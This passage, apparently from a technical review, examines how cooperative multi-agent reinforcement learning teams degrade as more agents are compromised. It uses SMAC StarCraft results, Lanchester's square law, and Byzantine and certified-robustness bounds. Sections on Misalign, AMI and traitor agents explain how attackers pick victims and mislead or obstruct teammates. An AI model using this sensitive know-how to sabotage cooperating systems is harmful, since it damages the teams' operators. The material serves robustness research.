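Testing a team with different numbers of compromised agents would show how the damage grows as well as how large it is. If each additional compromised agent lowers performance by a similar amount, an operator can notice the decline and estimate how many more the team can tolerate. But if the team keeps winning until one more compromised agent makes it fail, good test results give no warning. Few published experiments vary the number of compromised agents while keeping the attack the same, and nearly all of those use simulations. Whether the damage looks smooth or abrupt also depends on what the experimenter measures.

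### Reward, win rate and attacked steps

Reward and win rate can follow very different curves in the same battles. When Zhou and Liu attacked a QMIX team on 3s5z, its win rate reached zero with two victims, but its reward kept falling as they added more.

SMAC's scoring explains much of the difference. A Marine has 45 hit points, so on 8m a team can earn 8 × 45 = 360 points for damage, 80 for kills and 200 for victory. On the usual scale with a maximum of 20, damage and kills are worth 13.75 points and victory is worth 6.25. In the tests in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, a QMIX team lost every battle against AdapAM but still averaged 9.57 points, 70% of what a team can earn without winning. Under the 2020 attack on a fixed agent, it won 32% of its battles and averaged 14.56. If each victory earned the full 20 points, the defeats averaged

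(14.56 − 0.32 × 20) / 0.68 = 12.0.

The losing team's reward was only about a fifth lower under the stronger attack (9.57 instead of 12.0), but the win rate fell from 32% to zero. Many of these defeats were close, and a modest loss of strength decided them.

Win rates are also bounded at 0% and 100%, which makes the damage from almost any attack look abrupt somewhere in between. Converting a win rate w to log-odds, ln(w / (1 − w)), removes this effect. A fall from 98% to 91% and a fall from 56% to 20% are both about 1.6 on this scale, although the second looks much larger in percentage points.

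The damage from additional attacked steps looks more abrupt in win rates than in log-odds. When SKKA attacked a whole team on 2s3z, the win rate dropped from 56% to 13% between three and five steps, the steepest part of the curve. Each extra step up to the fifth lowered the log-odds of winning by 0.8 to 1.6, with no sudden jump. The win rates probably come from about 100 battles each, so the variation in these drops may be noise. The data fit a steady loss per attacked step better than a threshold at a critical number of steps.

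### Lanchester's square law as an illustration

A simple model of combat shows how a smooth loss of strength can cause an abrupt loss of battles. The engineer Frederick Lanchester published it during the First World War. Suppose that x soldiers fight y enemies, and that each soldier can shoot at any enemy. Each side then loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the size of the other side:

dx/dt = −b y and dy/dt = −a x,

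where a and b are the effectiveness of one soldier on each side. During the battle, the quantity a x² − b y² does not change, because its rate of change is −2abxy + 2abxy = 0. The team wins if this quantity is positive at the start. A side's strength therefore grows with the square of its numbers.

This example pits 25 Marines against 25 and assumes that the trained team's Marines are 1.5 times as effective as the enemy's. A disabled Marine neither shoots nor draws fire. The last column converts the outcome to SMAC's reward scale, on which victory is worth about 2.5 of the 20 points on this map.

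| Disabled Marines | Marines that fight | Own survivors | Enemies killed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 14.4 | 25 | 20 |
| 2 | 23 | 10.6 | 25 | 20 |
| 4 | 21 | 4.9 | 25 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 19 | 0 | 15.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 15 | 0 | 8.0 | 5.6 |

The team needs more than 25/√1.5 ≈ 20.4 Marines to win, so it wins with four disabled and loses with five. The reward does not fall before that point, because SMAC rewards harm to the enemy and does not penalize the team's own losses. The number of survivors does fall, and it falls faster as the margin shrinks. Disabling the first two Marines reduces it by 3.8, and disabling the next two reduces it by another 5.7.

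Real battles vary, so the win rate would fall gradually rather than in one step. If the team's advantage ranged from 1.3 to 1.7 between battles, its win rate would drop from 100% with three Marines disabled to 0% with six. The model also assumes that everyone can shoot at everyone. If soldiers fought one-on-one, as short-range Zealots more nearly do, strength would grow in proportion to numbers rather than to their square, and the same team would not lose until nine members were disabled.

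The square law fits the results of Lee and colleagues for teams with missing units surprisingly well. Under the law, seven Marines need an advantage of (8/7)² ≈ 1.31 to beat eight, and six need (8/6)² ≈ 1.78. On 8m, the IBAL team won 87% of its battles with one Marine missing, but no team coped with two missing. This is consistent with an advantage between those values for IBAL. Ordinary QMIX won only 13% with one missing, which suggests an advantage below 1.31. On 3m with one missing, the remaining two Marines would need an advantage of 2.25, and IBAL won 25%. Agreement on only two maps is weak support for the model.

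The number of disabled soldiers cannot explain the damage from attacks that last only a few steps. When Hu and Zhang's attacker targeted five Marines on 25m, it changed about 18.6 actions in battles of 58 steps. If each changed action wasted only one step for one Marine, the loss would equal 18.6 / 58 ≈ 0.3 of a Marine, whereas the illustration requires a loss of nearly five. The damage must come mostly from the consequences of the changed actions. For example, a Marine that steps into the enemy's range too early may die and miss the rest of the battle.

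### Experiments that vary the number of compromised agents

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* provides the clearest new test of how damage changes with the number of attacked agents. Its teams learned to maximise reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. In one task, six agents control two simulated robot hands that turn two objects around each other. The team incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which a particular finger moves outside its allowed range. The attacker tries to raise this cost by altering the observations of one, two or three randomly chosen agents, changing each number by at most 0.06. The table gives the total cost per episode for teams trained with four methods, under the version of the attack that directly targets cost.

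| Training method | No attack | 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents | Extra cost with 3 agents ÷ extra cost with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 | 1.6 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 | 2.6 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 | 3.2 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 | 2.4 |

If each agent added the same amount, the last column would contain 3 throughout. WCMASAC comes close, and the cost for MACPO levels off after the second agent. None of the four shows a sudden rise. The table rules out explosive growth, but the standard deviations are too large (about 40 for the MACPO team with two or three compromised agents) to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve. The sweep also stops once half the team is compromised.

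In all twelve attacked cases, the team's reward was slightly higher than without an attack, so an operator who monitored only reward would have missed the rising cost. On a simulated running robot with six agents, the cost also rose with the number of compromised agents for all four training methods. Random noise and an attack that makes actions as different as possible often caused the reward to collapse when they hit more agents, which makes them easier to notice.

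The same work proves an upper bound on the extra cost from one attacked step:

extra cost ≤ 2m²εLB.

A bound that grows with m², where m is the number of compromised agents, does not establish that damage accelerates, because the square comes from the proof. The proof multiplies the largest shift in the group's combined behaviour by the largest effect of changing all m actions. The shift is at most mεL, where ε is the largest change to an observation and L limits how sharply an agent's behaviour responds to its observation. The effect is at most mB, where B is the most that one agent's action can change the expected future cost.

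Altering the agents one at a time gives a tighter bound from the same assumptions. Each alteration shifts one agent's action probabilities by at most εL, and that agent's action can change the cost by at most B, so each agent adds at most εLB and all m add at most mεLB. This bound is linear in m, which fits the measured costs better. Under these assumptions, then, a team can collapse abruptly only if B is large, in which case a single agent can already do a lot of damage.

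Choosing victims at random can make the average curve look smoother than the individual runs. Suppose that one of the six agents controlled the finger with the limit, and only that agent's failure mattered. A random set of m compromised agents would include it with probability m/6, so the average cost would rise linearly with m even though every run was all or nothing. The published averages cannot show whether something like this happened.

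Choosing the most harmful agents first has the opposite effect, with the damage concentrated at the start of the curve. SKKA ranks its victims by importance, and with its seven-step window on 2s3z, attacking the first three agents lowered the team's log-odds of winning by 3.4, 1.6 and 1.0. But when soldiers in the army of 144 were chosen at random, later ones did more damage each than earlier ones. These attacks and teams differ in many other ways, but a curve of damage against the number of compromised agents is hard to interpret without knowing how the agents were chosen.

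*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* covers the widest range of tasks, 22 in all, and confirms how much the rule for choosing agents matters. Its main attack, Misalign, trains a network to predict each agent's observation from its teammates' observations. The attacker then makes small changes to the observations that raise the prediction error, so that the agents no longer see the same situation. In StarCraft, they might disagree about which enemy is weakest and stop concentrating their fire. To attack only m agents, Misalign picks the m whose observations the network predicts best, on the reasoning that most of the team agrees with them.

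Charts show the returns for different numbers of victims, and the printed numbers compare well-chosen victims with random ones. In both groups, the attack pushes each victim's observation in an unrelated direction. In one task, three agents must all act together to collect food. With changes of up to 0.25 and one victim, choosing well lowered the return by 4% of its normal value more than choosing at random did. With two victims, the difference was 58%. Since a team cannot lose more than its whole return, attacking the random pair lowered it by at most 42%, and attacking the chosen pair by at least 58%.

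In a StarCraft battle of ten Marines against eleven, choosing three victims well instead of randomly lowered the return by an extra 4 to 10% of normal, depending on the size of the changes. With seven victims, choosing well lowered it by an extra 14% at the smallest size and gave no advantage at the larger ones. One would expect this when the attacker already alters most of the team, because a random choice then misses few important agents.

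*CuDA2* (2024) adds hostile agents instead of converting members of the team. In its StarCraft maps, six or eight Marines face an equal number of enemies, and one, two or three extra Marines on the team's side are traitors. The traitors cannot shoot their teammates, but they can bump into them and break up their formation. Their reward is the negative of the team's reward. Because the number of loyal Marines stays the same, any extra defeats must come from obstruction, whereas converting a member also removes firepower. However, a traitor that draws enemy fire may accidentally protect the loyal Marines.

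### One agent that misleads the others

Other experiments use only one hostile agent, so they give a single point on the curve, but they can show why that point is so low. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced AMI, the attack used as a fixed-agent baseline for AdapAM. AMI controls the first agent in the team. The attacker is rewarded when the team fails and earns an additional reward for drawing its teammates towards harmful actions. A second learned policy selects those actions for each teammate. To estimate its influence, the attacker trains a model that predicts its teammates' next actions.

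The interaction-breaking attack relies on mutual information, which is a poor measure of an attacker's influence because the attacker can raise it by matching what its teammates were going to do anyway. Li and colleagues split mutual information into two terms and kept only the one that reflects the attacker's effect on its teammates. In tests on the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z and on a simulated robot, attacks that used ordinary mutual information often did worse than attacks with no influence term.

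In replays of ten Marines against eleven, the compromised Marine lured some of its teammates off course, splitting the team into two groups that met the enemy at different times. The Marines also spread their shots over several enemies. The square law, under which a group's strength is proportional to the square of its size, suggests why splitting a team is so harmful. Losing one Marine out of ten reduces the team's strength from 10² = 100 to 9² = 81, and splitting the other nine into groups of five and four that fight one after the other reduces it to 5² + 4² = 41. An attacker might need only a few steps at the right moment to cause such a split, though the attack in these replays ran throughout the battle.

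A test with ten small wheeled robots, which had learned to gather in one place, produced a milder effect. The compromised robot moved away and one other robot followed it, while the other eight gathered as usual. Under the rival attacks, no other robot followed. Each attack ran ten times on the real robots, so this is one of the few results here from outside a simulator.

### Teammates that compensate

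Teammates, however, can compensate for the first compromised agents and keep damage from growing much at first. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows replays in which teams trained against the attack shielded their weakened members, while ordinary QMIX teams lost the same battles. This compensation depends on training and uses up healthy agents, so it probably runs out at some point.

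The cooperative-resistance term in *Vulnerability Analysis* puts this idea in mathematical form. Let a_M be the actions of the compromised agents and a_U those of the others. The attacker expects the other agents to adjust their actions by a small amount ν that lowers the predicted future cost Q. It therefore chooses

max over a_M [ min over ν Q(s, a_M, a_U + ν) ].

Each healthy agent can adjust its actions by at most α times their normal spread. At α = 0, the attacker assumes that the others act as before. At a road junction with six vehicles, one of them compromised, the attack was strongest when α was between 0.04 and 0.06. At larger values, the attacker prepares for more help than the other vehicles provide.

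The work also proves that when the team is exactly at its safety limit and the healthy agents' actions have any effect on the cost, some small change in those actions cancels a small rise caused by the compromised agents. But the agents have fixed networks, and nothing guarantees that they will make this change. In the experiment with two hands, a single compromised agent raised the cost in all four teams, by between 6 and 40 units, so any compensation was far from complete.

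A team that can compensate for one compromised agent may not be able to compensate for two. *Vulnerability Analysis* measures this effect as the damage from changing several agents' actions together, minus the sum of the damage from changing each agent's actions alone. The difference is large and positive for two agents that can cover for each other. A team with many such pairs can show little damage until both members of one pair fail.

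### Spare members and specialists

A team with spare members can lose some of them without harm, but it fails once too few remain. In the three-agent illustration, where a step earned a reward only if two of three agents acted, losing one agent did no damage. Occasional failures by healthy agents make this threshold more gradual too. Suppose a task needs eight of ten agents to succeed, and each healthy agent succeeds 90% of the time. The team completes the task 93% of the time with no compromised agents, 77% with one, 43% with two and never with three. Each additional compromised agent lowers the success rate by more than the last, although all the agents are equally important.

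In the food-collection tasks where all the agents must act at once, the team has no spare members. An attacker that fully controlled one agent could make the team fail completely by keeping that agent away from the food, and compromising more agents would add nothing. The attacks in those tests changed what the agents saw only by a limited amount, so the attacked agents could still do their part some of the time.

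Episodes can also get longer before they fail. In one of the ordinary food-collection tasks, where agents don't all have to act together, Misalign's largest changes lengthened the average episode by 286%, to almost four times normal. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks* argues that an attacker with little access can more realistically aim to delay a team than to make it fail completely, and that delay is still harmful because a slow team keeps using energy and computing time. A test that records only whether the team finished would miss this damage.

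The threshold is also one when a team has an indispensable member, such as the Colossus on 1c3s5z. Choosing victims at random would hide this, as in the finger example. If only the Colossus mattered, the average win rate would fall linearly, to about 89% with one random victim among the nine units, 78% with two and 67% with three. An attacker that knew which unit to pick would need only one victim, but an operator who saw these averages might conclude that the team degrades gracefully.

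For such a team, protecting one agent would help more than adding several. For a team of identical Marines, the number of spare members matters more, and a planner could roughly estimate it with the square law. In the illustration with 25 Marines, raising their advantage from 1.5 to 2 would lower the number needed to win from 21 to 18, so the team could lose seven members instead of four. A stronger team is therefore harder to defeat even if its defences are no better. Testing on maps where QMIX nearly always wins, as is common, does not show how large its advantage is.

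### Designs with a provable threshold

Some systems have a threshold by design. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, protect agents that send one another messages. Their method assumes an attacker can arbitrarily replace fewer than half of the messages an agent receives. Each agent learns to act on its own observation plus a random sample of k messages. Once deployed, it computes an action for many different samples of k messages and combines the results, taking the median if the actions are numbers, such as steering angles.

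This works as long as more than half of the samples contain no false message. The median then lies within the range of actions that the agent would choose from true messages alone, whatever the false messages contain. With N messages, C of them false, the condition is

(number of ways to choose k from N − C) > ½ (number of ways to choose k from N).

In a team of ten, each agent receives nine messages. If it samples one message at a time (k = 1), the condition holds with up to four false messages. If k = 2, there are 36 possible samples. Two false messages leave 21 clean samples, but three leave only 15, which is less than half, so the limit is two. The limit is one for k = 3 or 4, and for k = 5 the method cannot guarantee protection against even one false message. An agent that combines more messages at a time can coordinate better but tolerates fewer false ones.

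If the agent instead chooses from a list of actions, it takes a majority vote among the samples, and the guarantee also requires the winning action to have more votes than the contaminated samples could supply. In both cases, the guarantee covers only the agent's choice of action, so the protected agent may still take a poor action if a true message would have led to it.

The classical limit for reaching agreement is stricter. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked when loyal generals can agree on an order if some of the generals are traitors who send conflicting messages. With ordinary messages, the loyal generals can always agree only if fewer than one third of the generals are traitors. A team of ten agents can therefore tolerate up to three traitors, and a team of eight can tolerate up to two.

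The case of three generals with one traitor shows why. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. If Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from Lieutenant 2, Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether the commander sent different orders or Lieutenant 2 is lying. Lieutenant 1 must therefore attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and told Lieutenant 2 to retreat, Lieutenant 2 must retreat by the same reasoning, so the two loyal lieutenants disagree.

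The one-third limit for agreement depends on what traitors can forge. If the generals sign their messages and nobody can fake a signature, Lieutenant 2 can't invent an order, and the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. The one-half limit for messages concerns a different goal, so neither limit replaces the other. Each of Sun and colleagues' agents only has to avoid choices that depend on false messages, and the agents don't need to agree.

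A guarantee can also weaken gradually before it stops holding. Hu, Wang and Chen proved a bound on the reward lost in cooperative bandits. The bound grows without limit as the share of compromised neighbours that an agent prepares for approaches one half, so the guarantee becomes very weak well before that threshold.

The proofs stop applying at these thresholds, but the team may not start to fail there. With five false messages out of nine, an agent that uses the median may still choose well if the false messages disagree with one another. A team below the threshold can still lose, because the proofs limit only the harm a compromised agent can do by lying to its teammates, not the harm it can do through its own actions. A Marine that reaches the right agreement with the others and then walks away from the battle satisfies every condition of the theorem. On 2s3z, losing one unit was enough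 to defeat an ordinary QMIX team every time.
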